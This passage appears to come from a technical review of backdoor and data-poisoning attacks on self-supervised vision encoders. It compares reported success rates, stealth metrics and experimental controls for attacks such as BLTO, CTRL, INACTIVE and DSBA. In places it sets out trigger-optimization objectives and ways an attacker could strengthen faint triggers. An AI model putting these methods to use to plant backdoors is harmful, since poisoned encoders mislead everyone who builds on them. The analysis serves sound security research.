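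But the high shares in the last column don't prove that the CIFAR-10 backdoor is strong either. The trigger may already have moved the remaining images most of the way to the target class, so that a weak backdoor was enough to move them the rest of the way. A better test would weaken the trigger until it no longer worked on a clean encoder, then try it at that strength on a poisoned one. Sun and colleagues varied the strength of BLTO's trigger and found that the ASR rose with it, but they ran this test on poisoned encoders.

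The correction also reverses the ranking on CIFAR-10, where BLTO beats Noisy Alignment before the correction but loses to it afterward. Chen, Gui and colleagues did not correct the rates for their own attack, Noisy Alignment, but this makes little difference. Their visible patch appears to have scored 8% to 9% on clean CIFAR-10 encoders, and subtracting that would lower Noisy Alignment's rate with MoCo v2 from 75.9% to about 68%.

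### BLTO's own baseline

The paper that introduced BLTO seems at first to contradict this finding. Its main table has a "non backdoor" row, with rates of 10.0% to 10.4% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on the two 100-class datasets. If Sun and colleagues had tested clean encoders with BLTO's trigger, these figures would mean the trigger has no adversarial effect.

They do not name the trigger used for this row, and there may not have been one, since unaltered images would give the same rates. The table also compares three attacks, each with a different trigger that would need its own baseline, but it has only one "non backdoor" figure for each dataset and SSL method. Most likely, the row does not test BLTO's trigger, in which case the two groups' results do not conflict.

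The paper's other results are mixed. Sun and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by distillation, training a new encoder on clean images to imitate the poisoned one. The ASR fell only from 90.3% to 81.1%, although distillation had worked against the visible patch. We would expect this if the trigger fools clean encoders, but a backdoor that is hard to remove could give the same result.

However, the ASR rose with the poisoning rate, so the poisons must have contributed something. In the test of SimCLR's temperature, the trigger also did no better than chance on some encoders trained on the poisons, which is hard to reconcile with a trigger that succeeds on 80% to 90% of images on similar clean encoders. That test conflicts with other results in the paper, so it is weak evidence. Still, the adversarial effect may depend on the encoder. The encoders of Sun and colleagues had a clean accuracy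 of about 90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70% to 83% for the BLTO encoders in the later study.

One table in the BLTO paper appears to confirm the adversarial effect directly. It lists an ASR of 90.88% for a MoCo encoder with no backdoor, which would fit the later finding almost perfectly. But the figure is probably a copying error:

| Table | Column | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | No backdoor | 85.41% | 90.88% |
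| MoCo | Visible patch | 90.10% | 91.27% |
| Batch size (SimCLR) | 256 | 86.05% | 90.88% |
| Batch size (SimCLR) | 512 | 90.10% | 91.27% |

Three of the four figures in the MoCo rows also appear in the table on batch size, which describes a different experiment, and this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The MoCo table also lists 95.5% for CTRL, far above the same group's results for CTRL with the other three methods on CIFAR-10. None of the MoCo baselines is usable as evidence, so there is no reliable figure to compare with BLTO's 96.8% in that table.

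### Narcissus has the same problem

Narcissus, the attack on supervised learning that Sun and colleagues also tried on SSL encoders, raises the same doubt. Its trigger is a single pattern δ that solves

minimize Σ L( f(x + δ), t ) over all δ with no value larger than ε

Here f is a surrogate classifier, t is the target class, L is the classification loss, and the sum runs over pictures x of the target class. If the target class is "bird", the pattern raises the probability that the surrogate assigns to "bird" for pictures of birds. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Narcissus* that adding the pattern to any image should then make "bird" as likely as possible. The same description fits a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools a clean model on most images.

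With 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, Narcissus reached an ASR of 97.4% on a supervised classifier. The results table lists 0.44% for a clean classifier but does not name the trigger for that column. Unaltered images would give about the same figure, because the clean classifier got 4.4% of images wrong, which is about 0.5% per class if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. As with BLTO's "non backdoor" row, the figure might mean that the trigger has no effect on a clean model, or only that nobody applied it.

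Sun and colleagues do not report Narcissus's success rate on clean encoders, so its success with SimCLR and BYOL could come from a backdoor, an adversarial effect, or both. With SimSiam, the ASR was 3.5%. If they counted the trucks among the test images, as their 10% baseline suggests, the pattern must have caused most real trucks to be misclassified. The pattern changes what an encoder extracts from an image, but not always in the direction the attacker wants.

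### The control that is missing

Every study of an optimized trigger needs to test the same trigger on an encoder trained on clean data. The clean encoder should match the poisoned one in architecture, SSL method, augmentations and length of training, and the experimenter should build and test both classifiers in the same way. The clean encoder must also be newly trained, because the surrogate is the one network that the trigger is sure to fool. Since training runs vary, one clean encoder is not enough when the difference between the clean and poisoned encoders is only a few points.

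A second control would test whether the poisoned encoder has learned this particular trigger. The attacker could train another generator for the same target class, starting from different random weights, and try its trigger on the encoder poisoned with the first generator's data. If the poisoning makes both triggers more effective by the same amount, it has made the encoder easier to push toward trucks in general.

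Sun and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the clean-encoder finding, and no other group seems to have repeated the test. Dai and colleagues confirmed BLTO's high ASR on poisoned CIFAR-10 encoders, but that result would be expected under both explanations. The first control would only require running the triggered test images through a clean encoder, which any study that compares clean accuracy with and without poisoning has already trained.

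## Do these triggers work on training methods, architectures and datasets the attacker did not see?

An attacker who posts pictures on the web does not know how the victim will train on them. In the tests so far, BLTO's trigger worked with most SSL methods and networks, while CTRL's success varied widely. Nearly all of these tests used CIFAR-10, where BLTO's trigger also works on clean encoders, so a high success rate there does not prove that the backdoor transfers. Research groups have also reported success rates for the same attack on the same dataset that sometimes differ by more than 50 points.

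Two newer invisible triggers, INACTIVE and DSBA, don't help answer this question because the attacker controls the training in both attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose that kind of attack for INACTIVE partly because it transfers better.

### From one SSL method to another

Sun and colleagues trained BLTO's surrogate with each of three SSL methods and attacked CIFAR-10 encoders trained with each of the three.

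| ASR of BLTO | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam surrogate | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| SimCLR surrogate | 91.5% | 78.6% | 87.6% |
| BYOL surrogate | 72.0% | 76.4% | 74.1% |

The trigger made with the SimSiam surrogate transferred best, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 93% against the other two methods, compared with 83% for the SimCLR surrogate and 73% for the BYOL surrogate. The average ASR was almost the same whether the surrogate and victim used the same method (84%) or different ones (83%).

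The BYOL surrogate's low rates may be weak evidence about BYOL itself. If one generator produced all the triggers in that row, a single poor training run would have lowered all three figures, and Sun and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

Only three of the nine rates are above 90%, which is about the highest rate that Chen, Gui and colleagues found for BLTO's trigger on clean CIFAR-10 encoders. The table therefore shows that the trigger carries over between methods, but measuring how much of this is due to the backdoor would require testing the same triggers on matching clean encoders.

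BLTO also works on MoCo v2. Sun and colleagues' own MoCo figures are unreliable, but Dai and colleagues measured an attack success rate above 90%, and Chen, Gui and colleagues measured 99.1%. CTRL, which uses the same ripple against every victim, failed against MoCo v2 in Dai and colleagues' tests.

### From one architecture to another

Both attacks have been tried on four small convolutional encoders, all trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

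| Victim's network | ASR of CTRL | ASR of BLTO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 79.8% | 91.5% |
| SqueezeNet | 54.8% | 88.9% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 38.3% | 87.5% |

CTRL's attack success rate on ShuffleNet was less than half its rate on ResNet-18, although Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is insensitive to the choice of encoder. Encoder quality doesn't explain the drop, since MobileNet and ShuffleNet had nearly the same clean accuracy (76.4% and 76.2%). Some of the drop could be chance, because CTRL's results seem to vary a lot between training runs.

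BLTO's ASR was much steadier. Sun and colleagues also tested ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and two versions of RegNet, and the ASR stayed between 86.8% and 93.4% across all eight networks, even though the attacker had used only ResNet-18 as the surrogate. But perturbations that fool one clean convolutional network often fool others, so BLTO could have achieved much of this consistency without a backdoor.

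A test on ImageNet-100 is more informative, because BLTO's trigger appears to be less effective on clean encoders there. Sun and colleagues optimized the trigger against a ResNet-34, then used it to attack a small vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate. The ASR was 82.7%, compared with 96.5% on a ResNet-34.

This is good evidence of transfer to a very different architecture, but it comes from a single target class, and every training image in that class carried the trigger. The transformer's clean accuracy was 63.4%. Sun and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned transformer, so the effect of the poisons on accuracy is unknown.

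### Other training data and other downstream tasks

To test BLTO on unfamiliar data, Sun and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 in the victim's training set. They poisoned 1% of the mixed set, choosing only CIFAR-10 images.

| Share of CIFAR-10 in the mixture | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.8% | 99.4% |
| 25% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 89.6% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 91.3% |

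The attack worked best when CIFAR-10 made up 1% of the mixture. If the percentages are exact, the poisons accounted for that entire 1%, so every CIFAR-10 image in the training data was a truck with the trigger. Without clean CIFAR-10 trucks, the encoder may have tied the trigger more closely to trucks. Dai and colleagues similarly think an attack failed in their tests because the many clean images of the target class interfered with the backdoor. The encoder trained on the 1% mixture was also less accurate, which may have made it easier to fool.

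The test is easier for the attacker than it sounds. The attacker optimized the trigger on CIFAR-10, and the clean accuracies suggest that the test images also came from CIFAR-10. Only the rest of the victim's training set was new to the attacker.

In another test, the victim trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-10 and then built a classifier for STL-10. The ASR was 94.7% for SimCLR, 96.2% for BYOL and 87.6% for SimSiam, slightly higher than on CIFAR-10. The two datasets contain different photographs but share nine of their ten classes, including the target, "truck", although Sun and colleagues describe them as having no overlap. The result therefore shows that the trigger works on new pictures of familiar classes, but not what happens when the classifier has no "truck" label.

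Li and colleagues tested CTRL with a downstream classifier that lacks the target class. Such a classifier cannot produce the attacker's chosen label, so they measured how much the trigger reduced accuracy. With a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 and a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones.

When the target had been "truck" and the new task had no such class, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train". Yue and colleagues point out that an attacker in this case can find out which label the trigger produces only by testing it on the finished classifier.

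Li and colleagues do not report how much the trigger lowers a clean encoder's accuracy in this test. CTRL's trigger doesn't push images toward the target class on clean encoders, but it might still cause other mistakes, especially at the doubled strength used at test time.

A harder test seems to exist only for Noisy Alignment, the visible attack that joins two pictures side by side, and not for CTRL or BLTO. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-100 but took the reference images, and apparently the downstream task, from other datasets. With MoCo v2, the ASR fell from 84.8% to 77.1% when these came from a different set of 100 ImageNet classes, to 59.0% with STL-10 and to 42.9% with CIFAR-10. An attacker who collects pictures from the web would usually face a similar mismatch.

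### Why do papers disagree about CTRL?

Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 85.3% for CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, while Sun and colleagues measured 32.2%. Both groups poisoned 1% of the training set and left out blur. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to their better-trained encoders, but this explanation fits CIFAR-10 and not the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Research group | Clean accuracy | ASR, SimCLR | ASR, BYOL | ASR, SimSiam |
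|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 80–82% | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sun and colleagues | 90–91% | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Li and colleagues | 48–53% | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sun and colleagues | 61–62% | 53.5% | 85.7% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Li and colleagues | 40–46% | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Sun and colleagues | 71–77% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% |

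Sun and colleagues had higher clean accuracy than Li and colleagues throughout. Yet their ASR for CTRL was also higher in three of the six comparisons on the two 100-class datasets, and twice as high with BYOL on CIFAR-100.

The accuracy gap may be weak evidence about the encoders, because on CIFAR-10 Li and colleagues built their classifiers with 500 labeled images, while Sun and colleagues used all 50,000. Li and colleagues found that more labels raised both clean accuracy and CTRL's ASR. The larger labeled set could account for some of Sun and colleagues' higher accuracy, but it should also have raised CTRL's ASR.

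Other differences in training don't fully explain the gap either:

- **Training length.** Sun and colleagues list 800 passes through the data for one of their SimCLR experiments, against 500 for Li and colleagues. But when Li and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 passes, CTRL's ASR with SimCLR stayed above 75%.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how sharply SimCLR pushes similar images apart. Li and colleagues used 0.5, and Sun and colleagues list 0.2 for the same SimCLR experiment. A lower temperature might weaken CTRL, but BYOL and SimSiam have no such setting, and their rates fell too.
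- **Software.** Sun and colleagues credit their own implementation, yet they also say that their SimCLR and BYOL programs follow the code published with CTRL.

The 32.2% figure looks like the outlier when compared with other groups' results. Dai and colleagues measured 97.9% with SimCLR, and Chen, Gui and colleagues measured 81.1% without blur, though with five times as many poisons. CTRL can succeed on CIFAR-10, but an attacker could not rely on it without knowing the victim's settings.

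CTRL's results on ImageNet-100 are also inconsistent. Dai and colleagues found that the attack did about as well as chance there. Image size is one possible reason, since Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, while many programs train on ImageNet at 224 by 224.

CTRL adds a fixed amount, 50, to a wave's coefficient. If the attacker transforms an image of N by N pixels as a whole, this changes a color channel by at most 50 × 2/N:

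| Image width | Largest change from one wave |
|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 3.1 levels |
| 64 pixels | 1.6 levels |
| 224 pixels | 0.4 levels |

At 224 pixels, most pixel values would round back to their original whole numbers, so the poisoned images would contain little of the trigger. An attacker could avoid this by raising the trigger's strength above CTRL's default or by transforming the image in small blocks. A study that tested larger images without either change would underestimate the attack.

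### Why do papers disagree about BLTO?

For BLTO, the largest disagreement is on ImageNet-100, where Sun and colleagues reported nearly perfect success and Chen, Gui and colleagues did not. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Sun and colleagues | Chen, Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 96.5% to 99.8% | 31.6% to 77.6% |
| Poisons | About 1,300 (1%) | About 650 (0.5%) |
| Share of the target class poisoned | All | Half |
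| Victim's network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
| Blur during training | No | Half of views |
| Passes through the data | Not listed for this dataset | 300 |
| Classifier | Nearest neighbors | Linear |

Blur is probably not the cause, since BLTO still reached 99.1% when Sun and colleagues added blur. The encoders were also of broadly similar quality. Clean accuracy was 72% to 78% for Sun and colleagues' unpoisoned encoders and 66% to 72% for those of Chen, Gui and colleagues.

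The number of poisoned images is a more likely cause. When the attacker poisons the whole target class, every nautilus picture in the training set carries the trigger. When only half the class is poisoned, the encoder can also learn what a nautilus looks like from clean pictures. Sun and colleagues found that BLTO's ASR rises with the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, but they don't appear to have tested lower rates on ImageNet-100.

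The choice of target could matter as much. Sun and colleagues report results for only one ImageNet-100 class, the nautilus. With Saha and colleagues' visible patch, BYOL's false positive count varied more than tenfold across trigger-target pairs. If BLTO varies even half as much, results for one class cannot establish its typical success rate. Each new target also requires a new generator, and some generators may train better than others.

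Neither group states the size of its ImageNet-100 images. Chen, Gui and colleagues pasted 50-by-50-pixel patches on theirs, which suggests that, unlike Li and colleagues, they did not shrink the images to 64 pixels.

In a third measurement, Dai and colleagues found that BLTO's ASR was above 90% on CIFAR-10 and roughly 10% lower on ImageNet-100. This is closer to Sun and colleagues' result and suggests that the attack does work on ImageNet-100. The lower figures from Chen, Gui and colleagues show that the attack is less dependable than the original paper implies.

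### Batch size, learning rate and temperature

Victims also choose training settings that the attacker can't see. Sun and colleagues varied three of them for BLTO, using SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and found that two, batch size and learning rate, had little effect on the ASR. It was 90.9%, 91.3% and 89.4% with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 images. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, gave 91.8%, and doubling it gave 92.5%. CTRL seems more sensitive to batch size. Li and colleagues found that its ASR was generally higher with batches of 512 than with smaller ones.

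Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 cut BLTO's attack success rate from 82% to chance without reducing clean accuracy, so a victim could apparently disable the attack by changing only the temperature.

That conclusion would be premature, because the test conflicts with more of the paper's results than the SimCLR experiment at a temperature of 0.2. None of the four temperatures tested produced the 91.3% that Sun and colleagues report for SimCLR in their main results. In their MoCo experiment, BLTO reached 96.8% at a temperature of 0.1, although other figures in that table appear to be copying errors.

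Other groups' high success rates with SimCLR do not resolve the conflict. Chen, Gui and colleagues measured a 98.7% success rate on CIFAR-10 but did not report the temperature they used. Rerunning the temperature test with a clean encoder for comparison at each setting would show whether temperature affects the backdoor, the trigger's effect on clean encoders, or neither.

### Masked images, DINO and larger encoders

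Nobody appears to have published a test of CTRL or BLTO on masked-image models, on an encoder much larger than a ResNet-50, or on DINO-style training, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Chen, Gui and colleagues cite DINO's successor, DINOv2, as an example of training on web-scale data, but they don't attack it. The models most exposed to poisoned web images are therefore among those least tested against these triggers.

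For masked-image models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image, the closest evidence comes from visible patch triggers. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He et al., 2022) poisoned the training data of two such models, both vision transformers, using a 20-class subset of ImageNet. With one patch at a random position, the ASR was only 2.8 points above the baseline on CIFAR-10 and 13.8 points above on STL-10. With nine copies of the patch on each image, the ASR rose to 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on STL-10.

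Shen and colleagues suggest that masking often hid the single patch, since one of the models hides 75% of each image. The patch's pattern also mattered. On STL-10, three colored patches reached 62.7% to 98.1%, while a plain white one reached 7.2%.

The repeated patch worked on masked-image models, which aren't trained to give two views of an image similar representations. This weakens Saha and colleagues' suspicion that SSL backdoors depend on such training.

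The triggers of CTRL and BLTO cover the whole image, so masking would leave part of the pattern in every visible patch. The attack could still fail, because a masked-image model could learn to fill in the pattern without associating it with the attacker's target class.

Chen, Gui and colleagues tested a trigger similar to CTRL's on CLIP, which is trained on images and captions. After training on poisoned data, they measured an ASR of 59.3% for a pattern of regular stripes, compared with 99.9% for a visible patch. They did not test CTRL's ripple itself.

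Frequency triggers have done worse in contrastive clustering, which trains an encoder while sorting its images into groups without labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) gave each class its own visible patch during training, then put the wrong patches on the test images. It poisoned 10% of ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Triggered images reduced clustering accuracy from 88.4% to 73.3% for the paper's main method. The same recipe reduced accuracy from about 90% to between 29% and 71% for three other clustering methods.

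When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patches with a frequency trigger modeled on FTrojan, the source of CTRL's ripple, accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 85.8%. Some of this drop may not be due to a backdoor. They report that the patches lower a clean model's accuracy by half a point, but they do not report how much the frequency trigger lowers it. They did not try optimized triggers such as BLTO's.

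## Does making the trigger invisible weaken the attack?

In data poisoning, making a given trigger fainter usually lowers its attack success rate (ASR). ASR also depends on the trigger's design and how much of the image it covers, so a more visible trigger doesn't always succeed more often. A poisoner doesn't control training, but an attacker who does can make a faint trigger work almost every time.

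### Four measures of visibility

Papers on these attacks mostly judge visibility by formula, comparing triggered images with their originals. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change to a color value:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a fainter change. Halving every change adds about 6 dB. PSNR does not depend on where the changes are. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, changing every color value in a 5-by-5 patch by 51 levels gives the same PSNR as changing every value in the image by 8 levels, though the patch is far easier to see.

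Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. If two windows have the same average brightness, the formula reduces to

SSIM = (2σ_xy + C) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C)

Here σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances of the pixel values in the original and triggered windows, σ_xy is their covariance, and C is a constant, usually 58.5. Suppose a trigger makes alternate pixels 8 levels lighter and darker. On a plain sky, the SSIM is 58.5 / (64 + 58.5) = 0.48. On leaves whose brightness typically varies by 50 levels, it is 0.99. PSNR is 30.1 dB in both cases, although people notice the pattern much more easily on the sky. The original SSIM uses only brightness, so it would not measure CTRL's ripple, which changes only color.

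Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the internal features the network computes for each. A lower score means the images are more alike. LPIPS often matches human judgment better than PSNR does, but the score can be low for a change that people notice or high for one they don't.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections of images. A network extracts features from each collection, and the formula compares their averages μ and covariance matrices Σ:

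FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is again better. Because FID doesn't compare each image with its own original, a few badly altered images in a large collection can go unnoticed.

Zhang and colleagues used all four measures to compare INACTIVE, their own attack, with earlier ones.

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder's patch | 14.1 dB | 0.84 | 0.0769 | 53 |
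| Saha and colleagues' patch | 16.2 dB | 0.87 | 0.0964 | 118 |
| WaNet | 14.2 dB | 0.77 | 0.0743 | 98 |
| BLTO | 29.7 dB | 0.84 | 0.0094 | 36 |
| CTRL | 32.4 dB | 0.90 | 0.0003 | 71 |
| INACTIVE | 35.9 dB | 0.96 | 0.0090 | 16 |

How the triggers rank for invisibility depends on the measure. INACTIVE has the best PSNR, SSIM and FID, but CTRL's LPIPS is 26 times lower (lower is better). CTRL's faint ripple scores worse than BadEncoder's patch on FID. The ripple's FID was 8 on traffic signs and 158 on house numbers, though its PSNR was about 32.4 dB on both. WaNet scores as badly as a patch on PSNR partly because it bends the image, and PSNR compares pixels in fixed positions.

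The rows also come from different datasets. The figures for BLTO and for Saha and colleagues' patch are for CIFAR-10, while the others are averages over STL-10, traffic signs and house numbers, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Two figures that need correcting

BLTO's PSNR in the table is too low for the attack that Sun and colleagues describe. They allow no color value to change by more than 8 levels, so the mean squared error cannot exceed 64. The PSNR must therefore be at least

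10 log₁₀(65,025 / 64) = 30.1 dB

A PSNR of 29.7 dB corresponds to a typical change of 8.4 levels, more than the largest change allowed. Zhang and colleagues must have used a looser limit or calculated PSNR differently. The gap is small, but they classify BLTO as a visible attack, while Chen, Gui and colleagues call its trigger invisible.

The 32.4 dB PSNR listed for CTRL in the table fits its test images, not its poisons. The attacker adds a number M to two frequency coefficients in each color channel of a 32-pixel image. The mean squared change per channel is 2M²/1,024, and converting to red, green and blue roughly doubles it. This gives a PSNR of about 38 dB for the poisons, where M is 50, and 32 dB for the test images, where M is 100. By PSNR, CTRL's poisons are therefore fainter than INACTIVE's triggered images.

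### Trigger strength in poisoning attacks

By default, CTRL's trigger is twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images. Li and colleagues measured the effect of test-time strength in two experiments with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The PSNR figures below come from the calculation above.

| Test-time strength | Calculated PSNR | ASR, first experiment | ASR, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
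| 50 | 38 dB | 36% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 32 dB | – | 86.3% |
| 250 | 24 dB | 99% | – |

The two experiments' results differ by 31 points at a strength of 50, and the paper does not explain why. In both, a stronger trigger worked better. But reaching an ASR of 99% took a trigger five times as strong as the one in the poisoned images, and at that strength the ripple is about as visible, measured by PSNR, as the coarse stripes of Yue and colleagues.

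The attack collapses when the trigger in the poisoned images is also made too strong, so the attacker has a reason to keep it faint even if nobody inspects the images.

Sun and colleagues tested BLTO using BYOL on CIFAR-10. The ASR rose with the perturbation budget when they held the poisoning rate at 1%, and with the poisoning rate when they held the budget at 8/255. An attacker may therefore be able to compensate for a fainter trigger by poisoning more images. But a larger budget could also make BLTO's trigger more effective on clean encoders, so the higher ASR at larger budgets does not prove that the backdoor itself is stronger.

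A larger perturbation budget does not guarantee success either. Narcissus had four times BLTO's budget, which lowered the guaranteed minimum PSNR to 18 dB, yet its ASR was lower than BLTO's with all three SSL methods. The attacker's optimization objective can matter more than how much the trigger may change the image.

### Visible and invisible attacks side by side

Chen, Gui and colleagues compared visible and invisible attacks under the same training conditions. One visible attack, CorruptEncoder, places a target object and a patch on a background picture so that random crops often separate them. The table averages the results over MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR.

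| Attack | Trigger | Average ASR, ImageNet-100 | Average ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Alignment | Visible patch | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Saha and colleagues' attack | Visible patch | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| CorruptEncoder | Visible patch | 35.9% | Not tested |
| BLTO | Faint, optimized | 51.3% | 99.1% |
| CTRL | Faint ripple | 1.5% | 15.0% |

On ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment beat CTRL with every SSL method, and it beat BLTO with every method except BYOL, where BLTO led 78% to 71%. On average, BLTO did no better than the simple patch attack from 2021. BLTO did best on CIFAR-10, but most of its success there does not require poisoned data.

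Visible attacks generally did better on the larger dataset, but the attacks differ in more than visibility. Noisy Alignment, unlike CTRL, also trains the encoder to ignore the original picture. CorruptEncoder had a lower average than BLTO, even though its patch is as visible as the others.

Chen, Gui and colleagues say both invisible attacks are weak on ImageNet-100 because augmentation damages invisible triggers more than visible ones. This explanation fits CTRL, because blurring removes its ripple, but it fits BLTO less well, since Sun and colleagues found that blur did not reduce BLTO's success on the same dataset.

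One experiment comes closer to isolating the trigger's effect. Chen, Gui and colleagues kept Noisy Alignment's method but replaced the patch with a blended trigger, a pattern mixed faintly into the whole picture. The attack success rate rose from 82.3% to 88.2%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 66%. In a separate test on CLIP, a random-noise trigger reached a 99.8% success rate, compared with 99.9% for a patch.

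The six-point rise may be partly chance. Another table in the paper lists 84.8% for what appears to be the same patch attack, so results can differ by a few points between runs. It is also uncertain how faint the blended pattern and the noise are, because the paper gives no PSNR or similar figure for them. Still, the results are evidence against a general rule that patches work better. Unlike a patch, a blended pattern covers the whole image, so every crop includes part of it.

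Each of Noisy Alignment's poisoned images joins two unrelated pictures, which anyone looking through the training set could notice even if the trigger is faint. CTRL and BLTO have the harder task of hiding both the trigger and the fact that the picture was edited.

### INACTIVE: changing the encoder to suit a faint trigger

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack can be both invisible and highly effective. INACTIVE starts with a clean, pretrained encoder and trains a generator to add a trigger to any picture. The generator minimizes a sum of three losses:

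L = L_stealthy + 0.1 L_disentangle + 5 L_alignment

- **Stealth.** This loss rewards a high PSNR and SSIM and a low LPIPS. It also keeps the features of triggered images, as a group, close to those of clean images.
- **Disentanglement.** This loss pushes the hue, saturation and brightness of triggered images away from those of augmented images, so that the encoder does not treat the trigger as just another augmentation.
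- **Alignment.** This loss gives triggered images features similar to those of the reference images.

The attack first trains the generator on the stealth and disentanglement losses alone, then alternates between updating the generator and updating the encoder. The encoder has its own alignment loss and two losses that preserve its features for reference images and ordinary images. This alternation trains the generator to produce a faint trigger that the encoder can learn, while making the encoder more sensitive to that trigger.

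In a test on CLIP, hiding the trigger barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR). The invisible trigger reached 99.95% at a PSNR of 30.1 dB, while BadEncoder's white patch reached 99.99% at 10.0 dB. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, the invisible trigger's ASR averaged 99.1% over three downstream tasks at 35.9 dB, a typical change of about 4 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

But INACTIVE's attacker controls the training and knows the SSL method and its augmentations. Zhang and colleagues list its ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 next to the lower rates of CTRL and BLTO, but note that the threat models differ. The comparison shows the advantage of controlling the training, not that an attacker who can only poison the data could achieve the same result with a trigger this faint.

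Even with this control, an arbitrary faint trigger is not enough. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and attacked an encoder pretrained on STL-10:

| ASR of INACTIVE | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Generator starts untrained | 75.3% | 73.3% | 13.9% |
| Generator has no alignment loss | 10.2% | 7.5% | 23.4% |

The attack in the last row did little better than chance, even though the encoder still had its own alignment loss. Changing the encoder did not make up for a trigger that the attacker optimized only to be faint and unlike an augmentation.

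Removing the stealth loss destroyed the picture, lowering the PSNR to about 5 dB. The paper doesn't report the attack success rate for this version, so the test doesn't show how much making the trigger invisible lowers it.

INACTIVE's trigger is also less consistently invisible than its headline figures suggest. The paper reports an average PSNR of 41.1 dB over six combinations of pretraining and downstream data. But it separately reports 41.8, 43.6 and 25.7 dB for the three combinations with STL-10 pretraining, and with those figures the overall average would be only about 36 dB. A PSNR of 25.7 dB corresponds to a typical change of 13 levels, more than BLTO allows for any color value.

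With MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL and SwAV (an SSL method that groups images into clusters), the average ASR was 99.6%, but the average PSNR was 28.4 dB, below the minimum for an image within BLTO's limit. Zhang and colleagues describe these triggers as largely undetectable by standard image-quality measures, but the evidence that a very faint trigger can achieve near-perfect success is strongest for SimCLR.

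### DSBA and BadVision

Wang, Hasan and colleagues make a similar claim for DSBA, another training-control attack. As in INACTIVE, a generator makes a different trigger for each image, and the attack alternates between training the generator and the encoder.

Over nine combinations of datasets, the ASR ranged from 93.1% to 99.7%. The reported PSNR was 36.8 dB, slightly better than INACTIVE's. The paper also tests the cost of invisibility by removing its stealth losses one at a time:

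| Version of DSBA | ASR | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 99.7% | 36.8 dB | 0.99 |
| Without the loss on perceptual features | 99.7% | 25.2 dB | 0.51 |
| Without the loss on SSIM and overall size | 99.6% | 22.4 dB | 0.29 |
| Without the loss on peak size and texture | 99.5% | 20.1 dB | 0.61 |

Making the trigger much more visible did not raise the ASR, but the full method was already at 99.7%, which left almost no room for improvement. This ASR matches DSBA's best result among the nine combinations. Repeating the test on a combination where DSBA reached only 93.1% would show more clearly whether making the trigger invisible weakens the attack.

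Wang, Hasan and colleagues also reran INACTIVE under its earlier name, IMPERATIVE. Over the six combinations that both papers tested, its ASR averaged 80%, compared with 99% in the original paper. The PSNR was almost the same in both, at about 36 dB, so trigger strength probably does not explain the gap. The rerun may have used an earlier version of the method, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's attack than their own. An ASR of 80% is still strong for a trigger this faint, but it makes it more plausible than the original figures do that invisibility weakens the attack.

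A third training-control attack, BadVision, targets encoders for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, assume that the attacker alters an encoder such as CLIP and republishes it. They limit the size of the trigger as BLTO does, but use one pattern for every image. The attack has two stages:

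1. Freeze the encoder and optimize the pattern so that triggered images have features close to those of a chosen target image.
2. Freeze the pattern and fine-tune the encoder to bring those features closer still, while training it to ignore other small perturbations.

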